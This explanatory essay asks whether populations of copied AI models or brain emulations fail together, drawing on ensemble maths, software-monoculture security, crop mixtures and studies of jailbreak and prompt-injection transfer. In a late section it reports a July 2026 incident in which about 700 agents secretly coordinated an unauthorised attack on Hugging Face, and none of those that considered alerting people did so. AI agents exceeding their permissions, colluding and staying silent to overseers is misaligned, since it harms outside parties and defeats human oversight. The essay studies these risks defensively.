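Cohen and colleagues also identify a property that can guarantee a benefit from retraining on the same data. The property, replicability, sounds like the opposite of variety. A training method is replicable, in the version they use, if two different datasets nearly always lead to the same decision about a given case, provided the random choices are the same. Let ρ be the chance that the decisions differ. Any mistake then depends mostly on the random choices, and each retraining has a fresh chance of avoiding it. If one training run gets a case wrong with probability q, which must be below one half, the chance that k runs on the same data all do so is at most

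(2q + √ρ)ᵏ

for at least a fraction 1 − √ρ of datasets. With q = 0.1 and ρ = 0.01, five runs all fail with a probability of at most 0.24%, for at least 90% of datasets.

The amount of data needed for this guarantee grows roughly in proportion to 1/ρ², which is 10,000 in this example. Giving each of the five models its own dataset takes only five times the data, so Cohen and colleagues recommend separate datasets unless the developer needs replicability for some other reason.

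If the developer can't get more data, it can split what it has. Two models trained on separate halves will usually each be weaker than one trained on everything, but they can fail together less often than the better model fails alone. In the worst case, the single model's error is proportional to (d/n) log(n/d), where n is the amount of data and d measures how flexible the model is, while the joint error of the two weaker models is proportional to d/n. The result assumes that the labels are correct and that the model can fit them perfectly. Because it concerns joint failure, it's relevant to a loan applicant who can try two banks, but it doesn't guarantee that either bank will be more accurate.

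Firms that train on separate data lose some of the benefit if they start from the same pretrained model. Suppose half of all pretrained models lead to a 2% chance of error on some case and the other half to an 18% chance, for an average of 10%. If three firms each pick a pretrained model at random, the chance that all three systems err is 0.1³, or 0.1%. If the firms all start from the same randomly chosen model, the chance is the average of 0.02³ and 0.18³, or 0.29%, even if they do the rest of the training separately. The arithmetic is the same as in Eckhardt and Lee's model, with the quality of the pretrained model in place of the difficulty of the input.

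### When a weaker model is worth adding

Splitting the data among models makes each one less accurate but makes them differ more. Adding a weaker model to a team involves the same tradeoff. Whether this improves the team's answer depends on how the models' answers are combined.

If one correct answer is enough and can be reliably recognised, such as a mathematical proof that a computer can check, adding a weaker model can't reduce the team's accuracy. It helps whenever it solves a problem the others can't, and the only drawback is the extra compute.

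A vote is different, because a weaker model can overrule a stronger one. Suppose a strong model A votes with two weaker models, B and C, on yes-or-no questions. The vote differs from A's answer only when B and C both disagree with A. So the team beats A alone if

the chance that A is wrong and B and C are right > the chance that A is right and B and C are wrong.

If all errors are independent, a vote among A, B and C can be more accurate than A alone even when B and C are much worse than A. When A is wrong 10% of the time, the vote improves on A as long as B and C are each wrong less than 25% of the time. If they are each wrong 20% of the time, the vote is wrong 7.2% of the time. When A is wrong just 2% of the time, the limit for B and C falls to 12.5%.

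If B and C are instead identical copies, they outvote A whenever they disagree with it, so the team is exactly as accurate as the weaker model. Two weak models can improve on a strong one only if they differ from each other.

This may be why the best pair of models in the study by Nogueira and colleagues did not beat its stronger member. GPT-OSS alone had a reliability of 0.98, while teams that combined its programs with GPT-4.1-mini's reached 0.97. When three or five programs come from two models, one model always has a majority, and in some teams that is the weaker model. The researchers advise testing the strongest single model before paying for several.

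Averaging numerical estimates can tolerate a weaker model better, because the stronger model can be given more weight. Suppose neither model is biased, their errors have correlation r, and the weaker model's typical error is k times the stronger one's. A simple average then beats the stronger model when k is less than √(3 + r²) − r. With the best possible weights, adding the weaker model helps whenever k is less than 1/r.

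| Correlation between errors | Largest k at which a simple average helps | Largest k at which the best weighted average helps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.73 | No limit |
| 0.40 | 1.38 | 2.50 |
| 0.65 | 1.20 | 1.54 |
| 0.90 | 1.05 | 1.11 |

Fortuna and Bertalanič found a correlation of about 0.65 between different models' errors on estimation problems. At 0.65, adding a model whose typical error is 20% larger reduces the stronger model's typical error by less than 3%, even with the best weights. If the errors were uncorrelated, adding that model would reduce the typical error by 23%.

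Finding the best weights requires a set of similar cases with known answers. Tieman and Markou's score can't replace those cases because it doesn't show which model makes fewer mistakes.

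## How diversity holds up against attacks and shared bad information

The tests of backups and teams so far mostly concern accidents, in which a model happens to receive an input it fails on, such as a hard question or an odd radar echo. An attacker searches for an input that causes a failure and can reuse it for as long as it works.

Suppose two models each fail on one input in a million, and one input in a billion defeats both. The correlation between their failures is only about 0.001. If inputs arrive at random, the second model is an excellent backup, because it catches all but one in a thousand of the first model's failures. But an attacker who finds an input that defeats both can send it repeatedly, and the pair will fail every time. Safety against an attacker therefore depends on whether such an input exists and how hard it is to find. Average error correlation measures neither, so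 it can make a population look much safer than it is.

Widely used software is a more attractive target, and it also helps an infection spread. The technology blog Freedom to Tinker (2004) points out that each attempt to infect another machine is more likely to reach one that runs the same software.

### Worms and mixed networks

In 1997, Forrest and colleagues argued for diversity because a script that breaks into one machine will probably work on thousands of others with nearly the same software. If attackers had to write a new script for every machine, only machines with valuable information would be worth attacking, and their owners could use stronger protection. Forrest and colleagues proposed varying the software with little extra work, by randomising details of a program that make no difference to its user.

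They tested this against an attack that overwrites part of a program's memory and depends on knowing the memory's layout. They changed a compiler, the tool that turns source code into a runnable program, to add a random amount of empty space to larger blocks of memory. The attack stopped working, and two test programs ran at practically the same speed as before. The test covered only one attack on one program, and the change blocked only one of the attack's steps. Randomised copies still compute the same outputs, so this kind of diversity can stop some break-ins but cannot correct a wrong answer.

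Geer and colleagues were more worried about attacks that spread by themselves. Worms such as Slammer had spread quickly between Windows machines because nearly all of them had the same flaws. Windows accounted for 94% of consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002. Geer and colleagues proposed that no operating system should run on more than 50% of the machines in a government or a critical industry.

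A mixed population can stop a worm, but a limit of 50% may be too high. Suppose each infected machine contacts five others before someone repairs it. If every machine has the flaw that the worm exploits, each infection causes five more. If only one machine in ten has it, each infection causes an average of 0.5 more, and the outbreak dies out. At 50%, each infection still causes 2.5 more, so the worm will probably spread through most of the vulnerable machines. To stop the worm in this example, fewer than 20% of machines could run the flawed software, and a worm that contacts more machines would require an even lower limit.

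Bruce Schneier, who co-wrote the 2003 report, later doubted that a little diversity would achieve much. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010), he says that crops can have hundreds of varieties, whereas a company might use two operating systems, and "two is little better than one". He also argues that one system set up by experts is far safer than two set up by people who know each of them less well.

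### Two kinds of rice in one field

Field measurements provide evidence that mixing crop varieties can reduce disease. Glutinous rice sells for a high price but is prone to a fungal disease called blast. Farmers in Yunnan, China, grew it in single rows among a more resistant hybrid, and a team led by Youyong Zhu published the results in *Nature* in 2000. Mixing reduced the severity of blast by 94% and raised the yield of the glutinous rice by 89%, according to Rice Today, a magazine of the International Rice Research Institute, which took part in the work.

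The trial was unusually large. SeedQuest reports that it covered 812 hectares in 1998 and 3,342 in 1999. Blast incidence was 5% in the mixed fields, compared with the usual 55%. *Panicle blast and canopy moisture in rice cultivar mixtures* (Zhu, Fang and colleagues, 2005) again found that blast fell by more than 90% on the glutinous rice, and also found a 30–40% drop on the hybrid.

As in the worm calculation, one likely reason is that a spore leaving a diseased plant will often land on a plant it can't easily infect. But the trial differs from a population of computers or copied minds in several ways.

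The fields had four rows of the hybrid for every row of glutinous rice, so most of the plants were already resistant. The trial is good evidence that a resistant majority can protect a vulnerable minority, but much weaker evidence that two equally vulnerable varieties would protect each other, which is closer to the situation of a buyer who mixes two ordinary templates. Some combinations of varieties did not control blast, according to ECHOcommunity's summary of the *Nature* paper for people who work in farming.

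Part of the benefit may have come from a height difference that has no obvious equivalent in software. The glutinous rice stood 35–40 cm taller than the hybrid, which probably left its grain in drier air.

The biggest difference is how the harm travels. The fungus has to spread from plant to plant, so resistant plants along the way can block it. A false news report can reach every copy of a mind directly, without passing through other copies. The comparison with rice works better when a harmful message spreads from copy to copy. Even then, unlike the fungus, the message may be the work of a person who planned for it to affect several templates.

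### Which attacks diversity stops

In *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, Birman and Schneider (2009) reply that the usual warning about software monocultures is misleading, and they recommend a monoculture combined with automatic randomisation. (This is Fred Schneider, not Bruce Schneier.) They had explained why in a report on a workshop for the US Air Force, which planned to put almost identical software on all its new desktop computers. In that report, *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008), they argue that the danger depends on the kind of attack.

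| Kind of attack | What it exploits | With identical machines | With different machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration | A mistake in how someone set up the machine | Safer, because experts can perfect one set-up | Riskier, because someone will probably set up one of them badly |
| Technology | A programming or design error | Riskier, because every machine has the error | Safer against some of these attacks |
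| Trust | One machine's willingness to trust another | Fewer ways in | Riskier, because each kind of machine offers another way in |

Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of being able to break into any given kind of machine. An organisation that uses only one kind has a 10% chance of losing everything. If it uses five kinds with unrelated flaws, the attacker has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being able to break into all five, but a 41% chance of being able to break into at least one. If the machines trust one another, so that control of one gives access to the rest, using five kinds raises the chance of losing everything from 10% to 41%. Whether diversity helps therefore depends on whether the attacker needs to defeat every template or only one.

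Even against technology attacks, randomisation works only some of the time, and it often turns a break-in into a crash. A crash is better than a break-in if the machine holds secrets, but worse if it has to keep running. The advice to go ahead with a monoculture is also based on the belief that configuration attacks were the most common kind, which the workshop had no data to confirm. Birman and Schneider expected attackers to switch to the other two kinds once the easy configuration mistakes were fixed.

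They also point out that a standard is a kind of monoculture. If every email program has to run the same kind of downloaded code, a design mistake in the standard affects every program, whoever wrote it. Language models from different vendors may have a similar problem, because they all take instructions in ordinary language, often alongside text from strangers.

In *N-Variant Systems*, Cox, Evans and colleagues describe a stronger way to use diversity. A computer runs several variants of a program on the same input and checks for differences in behaviour. If no single input can compromise all the variants, an attack that succeeds against one will make it behave differently from the rest. This protection depends on engineers building variants whose weaknesses do not overlap.

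Identical copies can also help defend one another. *Application Communities*, by Locasto, Sidiroglou and Keromytis, proposes that copies of one program share the work of looking for attacks and warn the others when they find one. A warning is most useful to copies with the same flaw, so this is one of the few defences that uniformity improves.

### Inputs that mislead more than one model

Language models built separately may still share weaknesses. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests and to ignore instructions that strangers hide in emails or web pages. People can write inputs that defeat this training, and an input written for one model often works on others, which researchers call transfer.

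Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, studied what predicts whether a jailbreak that works on one model will work on another. They gave 10,329 harmful inputs to 20 open models from Meta, Alibaba and Google, trying each input ten times on each model. They also measured how similarly the models represent ordinary text by checking which of 10,000 harmless prompts each model treated as alike.

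An input that worked on one model was more likely to work on another if it worked strongly on the first and the two models represented text in similar ways. When the representations were very similar, strength on the first model always predicted success on the second well. It also did so for some less similar pairs, so a low similarity score does not guarantee protection. The pattern was clearer among the larger models.

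Angell and colleagues also tested whether making models more similar would increase transfer. In three pairs of models from different families, they trained one model on the other's answers to harmless questions. The models' representations became more similar, and inputs that misled the trained model became more likely to mislead the other. This is better evidence that similarity causes transfer than the comparison of finished models. It also suggests that a vendor who trains on a competitor's answers could come to share the competitor's weaknesses, even if none of those answers concerned safety.

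The transfer of attacks between model families can be very low, at least for some automatically generated inputs. *AnchorRep* (2026) tested 19 mostly older open models. Inputs generated against Mistral worked 56% of the time on Zephyr, a model built from Mistral, but only 1% of the time on Llama 3. Among pairs from the same family, attacks transferred more often when the models' representations were more similar.

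*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) suggests why some attacks transfer between networks and others do not. Two networks can give the same output for every input but represent the inputs differently inside. In that case, a misleading input that works on one also works on the other, but an attack on one network's internal representations transfers only if the two networks' representations are closely aligned. Using different templates may therefore protect better against tampering with a model's internal activity than against misleading messages.

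Public contests provide the best evidence about commercial models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a month-long contest in which almost 2,000 people tried about 1.8 million times to make 22 models break their rules, and succeeded about 62,000 times. Inputs that worked against the more robust models tended to work against the others too, and models from the same company had similar weaknesses. More capable models were not consistently harder to mislead.

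A later contest tested whether 13 models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, could be misled by instructions hidden in material such as emails, web pages and code. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) then took 2,679 inputs that had succeeded on at least one model and tried them on all the others. Success rates varied widely. Claude Opus 4.5 was the hardest model to mislead, and the 44 inputs that had misled it worked in 44–81% of tries on the other models. Inputs that had misled Alibaba's Qwen3 VL, one of the easier targets, never worked on Claude Opus 4.5 and worked 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but 25–64% of the time on more vulnerable models.

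Attack inputs do not work every time, even on the model they were written for. When Dziemian and colleagues took inputs that had beaten a Claude or GPT model and ran them again on that model, the inputs worked at least half the time. So switching to another company's model may have given little or no protection against the 44 inputs that beat Claude Opus 4.5.

These figures probably overstate transfer, because participants could adapt an idea that had worked on one model for use on another. Forty-four inputs is also a small sample. But the overlap went beyond broad ideas. One group of 63 almost identical inputs worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. The organisers have since repeated the contest, most recently in August 2026 according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), so the March results describe models that vendors have mostly replaced.

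If transfer is this uneven, the effect of a mixture depends on which template the attacker starts with. Suppose half of a population runs Claude Opus 4.5 and half runs Qwen3 VL. An input found by attacking Qwen3 VL should leave the Claude half unharmed, so the mixture would suffer less damage than a population of Qwen3 VL alone. But a population of Claude alone would resist that input altogether. An input found by attacking Claude is likely to work on many copies in both halves. Replacing copies of the most robust template with a weaker one for variety therefore usually makes the population easier to harm with this kind of attack.

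### Traders who read the same commentary

False information can mislead many models at once if they all rely on it, even if no one writes a special input to fool them. Ross and colleagues studied this with simulated traders, after testing whether models from different companies trade alike.

The first experiment, described earlier, tested seven models on 64 market scenarios. The scenarios varied the gap between an asset's price and its true value, the recent price trend, how much prices fluctuated, and what analysts thought. Each model answered each scenario five times. Ross and colleagues averaged those answers, removed the part that responded to the price gap, and calculated the correlation between the remainders for each of the 21 pairs of models.

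Pairs of more capable models traded more alike. A pair's average capability strongly predicted how similarly the two models traded, whether Ross and colleagues measured capability with a knowledge test or with user ratings. Whether the two models came from the same company made no significant difference. Together, capability and shared company explained 58% of the variation in trading similarity between pairs with the knowledge test and 47% with the user ratings.

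Ross and colleagues have too little data to support their conclusion that using models from more providers would not address the main reason for the correlation. Their paper says it tested seven models but lists eight, two from each of four companies. Any seven of these include only three pairs from the same company, which is too few to rule out an important effect of sharing a provider. The 2025 contest did find that models from one company shared weaknesses, though it measured a different kind of failure. The paper's 21 pairs also reuse the same seven models, so the link with capability is less certain than the statistics suggest.

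The remaining correlation isn't necessarily a shared error either. Two good traders might both respond sensibly to a price trend or an analyst's opinion, and the experiment would count this as correlated behaviour. Whether such agreement does harm depends on whether the models are right.

The next experiments tested this in simulated markets. Each market lasted 100 rounds and included traders run by a language model, traders who bought and sold at random, and a dealer who quoted prices. The asset's true value began at 100, jumped to 120 after a third of the rounds, and fell to 90 after two-thirds. The models received a noisy estimate of the true value, and their orders moved the price.

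When the models had accurate information, the price stayed closer to the true value as they replaced more of the random traders. Once no random traders were left, the average gap between the price and the true value was 1.33 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.69 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet was the most capable of the three but did worst, because it placed smaller orders in response to a gap of the same size. Trading alike helps when the models all see the same correct signal, because their combined orders push the price toward the true value.

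Ross and colleagues also gave every trader eight pieces of market commentary each round. In one version, the comments were mixed and harmless, and the models kept prices closer to the true value than random traders did. In the other, all eight comments claimed that the estimate of true value was 25–30% too high and told traders to use a lower figure. Pricing there got worse as the share of language models rose. With no random traders, the error was five to seven times what it was with only random traders.

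With harmless commentary, every order the models placed moved the price towards the true value. With the misleading commentary, only 68% of Gemini's orders did so, along with 54% of Haiku's and 42% of Sonnet's, which is worse than chance. This is a severe test, because the traders had little reason to doubt eight unanimous comments. It measures how models treat text they are given more than how they would trade with several conflicting sources.

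### A flawed template or a bad input

Each simulated market used only one model family, so the experiment does not show whether a mixture would have resisted the commentary. Ross and colleagues answer that question with theory. They divide the variance in a trader's behaviour, apart from its response to the price gap, into three parts: f, from habits that a model family shares; c, from circumstances that affect every trader; and i, from the individual trader. Then

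correlation within a family = (f + c) / (f + c + i)

correlation between families = c / (f + c + i).

Mixing model families reduces the effect of error variance shared within a family (f) but not of variance shared across all families (c). Suppose that f is 0.4 and c is 0.2. In a very large population with one family, the variance left after averaging is f + c, or 0.6. With five equally common families, it is f/5 + c, or 0.28, less than half as much. If misleading commentary raises c to 2, the variance is 2.4 with one family and 2.08 with five, so the same mixture removes only 13% of it.

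Identical starting conditions can raise c even without false information. All the simulated traders began with the same money and assets, so they tended to run out of cash at similar times whichever model they used. Ross and colleagues name this as the main source of c when the commentary is harmless.

The theory is probably too pessimistic in assuming that a false report affects every family in the same way. The three models followed the misleading commentary to different degrees, and in the contests, some models resisted inputs that misled others. A family that ignored the commentary would buy when the others sold, which would help correct the price.

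Two tests can help explain why many copies failed together. If the copies recover when they receive correct information, the input was at least part of the cause. If another template succeeds with the same input, something particular to the first template was part of the cause. Both can be true, as when someone writes an input to exploit one template's weakness. Switching to a new template works well when the old one is flawed, but helps little when the problem is a false report that most templates would believe.

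Varying what the copies read may be more effective. If five equal groups of copies use five different news sources, a false story in one source reaches only a fifth of the copies, even if they all run on the same template. This works only if the sources do not repeat one another's mistakes.

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, makes a similar distinction for AI systems that write software and check it for flaws. Two systems can share training data, an ancestor model, a training procedure, the surrounding software and sources of information, a method of checking, or a standard to check against. Choosing a system from a different vendor changes the training procedure and perhaps the ancestor model, but the two systems still share much of their training data and may run with the same tools, instructions and search results.

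Ghanem proposes testing a checker's independence by comparing how often it misses flaws from the system it checks with how often it misses flaws from elsewhere. If it misses 30% of that system's flaws and 10% of the others, the ratio is 3, and the checker is a poor choice for that system, whichever company built the checker. Nobody has measured this across writing, defending and attacking software together. Where an ordinary program can detect the errors, Ghanem suggests using one instead of another language model. In a market, for example, a program that blocks any order above a fixed size will still block it when all eight commentators agree that the trader should sell.

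## What this implies for populations of copied digital minds

People who write about digital minds expect very large populations to be copied from a few people, mainly because copying the best available worker is cheaper than training another. According to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, an article about *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects all the brain emulations, or "ems", in the economy to be copies of a few hundred people, or perhaps a thousand. Each person's copies would form a clan, possibly with billions or trillions of members. He thinks this would provide all the variety the economy needs, even if most of the originals were chosen for their productivity. He also expects the top few clans to do a slowly growing share of the work.

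Even with a thousand originals, reliability depends on how many of them do the same job. In his blog post *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson predicts that all the workers on some range of tasks will be copies of one intensely trained em. The economy could then be quite varied even if every air traffic controller were a copy of the same person. A critic at Econlib (2016) doubts that even the originals would vary much, and asks why ems wouldn't mostly be copies of the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics who serve their employers without complaint.

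*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) describes groups of related brain emulations (ems) whose members would sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. Such a group could save an em at its most productive moment, make a copy of that state for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. It could also test one saved state thoroughly, then copy it billions of times to staff an army, a bureaucracy or a police force whose members all have the same values. Replacing each copy after a short period would stop those values from drifting.

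Restoring a copy from a saved state removes whatever has happened to it since, which helps if an attacker has corrupted it, but the restored copy would still have every flaw that the testers missed. Shulman does not discuss shared technical flaws as such, but he warns that competition could spread risky changes. If some alteration made ems more productive but also more likely to go insane or change their values, competitors might have to adopt it to survive. Templates that started out quite different could then acquire the same flaw.

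Hanson replies that relying on a single em could also greatly reduce innovation. Copies that adapt to different tasks may be impossible to merge again, and the em that is best on average may be much worse at each task than a specialist.

In their joint work, Shulman and Bostrom treat the mass production of digital minds mainly as a moral and political question. *Digital Minds*, a survey of research questions, raises the possibility that their population could explode very rapidly if there are incentives to build conscious AI. Growth that fast would leave little time to find a template's flaws before its copies were widespread.

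### Ten templates instead of one

Nobody knows how often a template would fail, but suppose, for illustration, that each has a 1% chance per year of a flaw that disables all its copies. If everyone is a copy of one template, there is a 1% chance per year of losing everyone.

Now divide the population equally among ten templates. Suppose that 0.2 percentage points of each template's 1% come from causes common to all ten, such as a fault in software that they all run on. (Engineers call this a common-mode failure.) All other causes affect each template separately, with a yearly chance q of about 0.8%. For K templates,

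chance of losing everyone = 0.002 + 0.998 × qᴷ

chance that at least one template fails = 1 − 0.998 × (1 − q)ᴷ.

| Number of templates | Chance of losing everyone | Chance of losing at least half | Chance that at least one template fails | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.21% | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1% |
| 3 | 0.20% | 0.22% | 2.6% | 1% |
| 5 | 0.20% | 0.20% | 4.1% | 1% |
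| 10 | 0.20% | 0.20% | 7.9% | 1% |

The second template provides nearly all the protection against losing everyone. Adding more leaves the yearly chance at about 0.2%, and only removing common causes can lower it. If the rates stay the same and someone replaces each template that fails, the chance of losing everyone at least once in a century is 63% with one template and 18% with ten.

A third template is useful if losing half the population would be almost as bad as losing all of it. In that case two templates are worse than one, because a failure of either would be a disaster.

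The expected loss is 1% in every row, because mixing templates does not change how often each copy fails. The benefit of mixing is having survivors, who can keep essential services running, repair the flaw and perhaps restart the others from saved files.

Diversity increases the danger if one compromised template can cause the harm alone, for example because every template has access to the same dangerous weapon. The yearly chance of harm then rises from 1% with one template to 7.9% with ten.

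Specialisation can have the same effect. If an economy needs ten occupations and a different template fills each one, the failure of any one template can halt the economy. Hanson expects that employers will usually copy whole teams of ems together. A team of five different ems, none of whom can do another's job, has a 4.1% chance per year of losing an essential member.

Whether a second template helps therefore depends on how the minds share power and work. Shulman suggests that rival powers could enforce a treaty with joint inspection teams, made up of copies from each side, in which every member could alert the outside world. If a violation goes unreported only when every member is compromised, using two templates instead of one lowers the chance of an unreported violation from 1% to about 0.2%. But each extra template is another possible source of leaks. Shulman would limit this danger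 by allowing only short, public messages and regularly returning the inspectors to a saved state.

The 0.2% floor assumes that a common cause always disables every template. Suppose instead that it has a 0.4% chance of occurring each year, and that each template independently has an even chance of surviving it. It still adds 0.2 points to each template's risk, but the chance that it disables all ten is only 0.4%/1,024, or about 0.0004%. A bug in software that every template runs on would be closer to the original example, while a misleading message that works on only some templates would be closer to this one, where adding templates further reduces the chance of losing them all.

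The size of the common part matters most, but nobody has measured it for digital minds. In the original example, the common part divided by the total risk is roughly the correlation between two templates' failures, here 0.2. If disabling flaws were as correlated as different model families' answers in Begin and colleagues' study (0.40), the floor would be about 0.4%.

### Seven hundred agents

An incident in July 2026 shows how alike a large group of misbehaving agents can be. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of AI agents on a cybersecurity test, and each was supposed to work alone. Some found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 took part in an unauthorised attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. These counts come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.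 About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one unreleased OpenAI model, and about 5% were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Of the 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined in. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered alerting people, but none of them did. At least one agent judged the activity malicious and refused to take part.

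If each of the 700 potential whistleblowers had independently had a 1% chance of warning someone, the chance that none would do so would have been less than one in 1,000. So either the chance was far below 1% for nearly all of them, or something influenced them in the same way. Anyone relying on them for a warning would have had almost no protection.

Their shared template is only one possible explanation, because the agents were also communicating. They gave one another assignments, and one agent cited what its "peers" were doing as part of its reason for continuing. OpenAI names the messages between agents as one cause, along with impossible tasks and the models' persistence. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. People who were given the same impossible assignment and had peers to imitate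 might also have behaved alike. Most of the agents that OpenAI launched never joined, so sharing a template did not make every copy act the same way in every situation.

Shared templates also complicated the investigation, because METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to search the transcripts and copies of that model had taken part in the attack. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and could not rule out that the model's analysis was misleading.

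### What each kind of diversity can protect against

A population can vary at several levels, from the instructions its copies receive to how their templates were built. Variation at one level protects only against causes that differ at that level. Suppose the 1% risk consists of 0.1 percentage points from instructions and experience, 0.1 from fine-tuning, 0.3 from a particular training run, 0.3 from the vendor, and 0.2 from what all vendors have in common. The table shows the chance of losing everyone if the population varies at a given level and every level above it in the table, with enough variants that separate causes almost never disable them all.

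| What varies | Causes that every copy still shares | Chance of losing everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All of them | 1.0% |
| Prompts or experience | Fine-tuning, training run, vendor, common methods | 0.9% |
| Fine-tuning | Training run, vendor, common methods | 0.8% |
| Templates from one vendor | Vendor, common methods | 0.5% |
| Vendors | Common methods | 0.2% |
| Training data or methods | Whatever the different methods still have in common | Below 0.2% |

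The division of the 1% is invented, and the evidence is much better for some levels than others. Diversity also makes coordination harder, and it may raise problems of consent if the minds have interests of their own.

**Varied prompts or experience.** Assigning different roles reduced shared errors in the betting-market study, but varying the style of the prompt made no difference among AI judges. In preliminary tests after the July incident, OpenAI found that the system prompt and software it uses for its coding product could reduce attacks on outside systems to less than 1% of their rate with simpler research prompts. That result supports giving every copy the safer prompt rather than giving copies different ones.

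Varied experience should help more, at least against false information. An em that worked for years would accumulate far more individual experience than a prompt can supply, unless its owner kept restoring it to a saved state. The evidence supports varying prompts and experience as an easy way to protect against bad inputs, but not against a flaw in the template.

There is the least reason to count fine-tuned variants as separate templates. In the study of 150 small models, those from the same pretraining run had almost identical safety failures. OpenAI stopped training and running both the model behind the July incident and the models derived from it, so it seems to have thought the variants shared the original's risks. Using different variants can protect against a mistake made during one round of fine-tuning. Much more extensive retraining might protect against more, but a buyer would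 need evidence that it had.

**Several templates from one vendor.** Separate pretraining runs made safety failures somewhat less alike in that study, so they provide more protection than fine-tuning does. But a vendor can teach the same bad habit to several models. When OpenAI reviewed its training, it found that some of its models had occasionally learned to improvise ways of communicating with other agents, and that training had then reinforced the habit. Copies of two OpenAI models joined the July attack, but we can't compare how likely each model was to join because we don't know how many copies of each were launched.

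A vendor can also withdraw several templates at once. After the incident, OpenAI shut down a whole family of internal models, and later found and shut down another version from the same family. A population divided between two members of that family would have lost both, even if only one had a dangerous flaw.

Using several vendors prevents one company's bankruptcy, security breach or decision to withdraw its models from stopping everyone, even if the vendors' models make the same mistakes. The protection against shared mistakes is much less certain, since Chen found that errors were only slightly less correlated between companies than within them. The invented drop from 0.5% to 0.2% may therefore be too large.

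The misbehaviour in July was not unique to one vendor. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta have said their models also broke into real systems during tests. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies in which agents clearly violated people's intentions. These incidents were separate, so they do not show that one event would cause every vendor's models to misbehave at once.

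**Using templates built from different data or by different methods** has the best rationale of these options but little direct evidence. It worked best for image classifiers, but changing the data alone made little difference to small language models' safety failures, so a new dataset may not be enough. A brain emulation and a trained AI would differ much more than two language models do, although the AI might have learned from text written by people.

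The alternative can also be something other than a mind. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* recommends including human review and rule-based checks where possible, as well as AI judges with a different training history. It also warns that diversity may reduce consistency or efficiency.

A very different template might be less reliable. Suppose the only alternative has a 3% yearly chance of failure, including the same 0.2 percentage points from causes that affect both templates. Splitting the population equally between the two would double the expected loss from 1% to 2%, but would lower the chance of losing everyone from 1% to about 0.22%. The split is worthwhile only if losing everyone is much worse than losing half the population twice.

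### Are language models a fair guide?

This evidence may not extend to ems, because language models resemble one another for reasons that may not apply to people. Developers train them on many of the same web pages and on other models' answers, and tune them toward similar preferences. People have different genes and childhoods. Human readers agreed with one another much less than recent models did about which sentences in a document mattered most. Ems copied from different people would inherit at least some of this variety. Hanson also expects ems to adapt to their work, so even copies of the same person could become less alike over time.

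But human variety would exist mainly among the people who were copied. It could make a second template more valuable, but a million fresh copies of one em would share that person's misconceptions, however unusual.

Different people also make the same mistakes, as Knight and Leveson's students and the two dermatologists did. So even two ems copied from unrelated people could be poor backups for each other on difficult cases.

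Employers might reduce the variety further by copying similar people. Shulman expects the best candidates to combine productivity with suitable values and views about personal identity, because someone who regards deletion as death would be reluctant to work as a temporary copy. A few originals could also account for most of the population. If half of all ems came from one person and 999 other people supplied equal shares of the rest, two randomly chosen ems would have the same original about 25% of the time, as often as if there were four originals with equal numbers of copies.

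Even ems whose originals had nothing in common might all depend on the same program to simulate their brains, and a bug in it could disable every one of them.

Language models are a closer comparison for future trained AI systems, but they may still not be a good one. Developers may use new methods that produce different errors, or they may copy the most successful method, which would make errors more alike. Better models may make so few mistakes that shared ones matter less, although a single shared flaw could still disable a whole population.

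Most of the measured correlations concern wrong answers to short questions, not flaws that stop a mind from working, which limits what they can show about either kind of mind. Evidence from software engineering and security is probably more relevant to disabling flaws. It shows that separately written programs can contain the same fault and that one attack can work on several systems, and neither finding depends on how language models learn.

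The general lessons therefore seem to transfer to ems better than the numbers do. Copies will share the flaws of their template, and separate development does not guarantee independent failures. But correlations such as 0.40 or 0.65 are not estimates for ems. Unrelated ems might well make less similar errors of judgment than today's language models do, but be just as vulnerable to a fault in the software that runs them.

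### What to measure before relying on a second template

The most useful figure is how often something that disables one template also disables the other. In the two-template example, this is about 21%, compared with 1% if their failures were unrelated. Measuring it by waiting for real failures would take too long, because a joint failure with a yearly chance of 0.2% happens on average once in 500 years.

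Testers could instead collect cases that disable the first template and try them on the second. If they try 100 such cases and none of them disables the second template, that is reasonable evidence, at the 95% confidence level, that it would fail on at most about 3% of similar cases. The result provides little evidence about kinds of failure that nobody thought to include. Testers should also try cases that disable the second template on the first, because attacks transfer more often from a robust model to a weaker one than the other way around.

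Both templates need to be tested on the same job. Tieman and Markou borrow a distinction from ecology between functional diversity, which gives a group a wider range of abilities, and response diversity, where members doing the same job respond differently when conditions change. Only response diversity provides a backup. A lawyer and an engineer copied from different people may have very different weaknesses, but neither can replace the other.

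Tests should also let copies of different templates communicate. Two templates may fail independently when their copies are kept apart, but when the copies can talk, those of one template may persuade those of the other to join in, as some agents seem to have done in July. Testers could measure this by putting compromised copies of one template among sound copies of the other and counting how many of the sound copies follow the compromised ones.

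A buyer should also check the templates against Ghanem's list of what two systems can share, and find out who can update or withdraw both. Vendors may not disclose all of this. Tieman and Markou tested their compression measure on benchmark questions and left agents to future work, so a good score is not enough to count two templates as separate.

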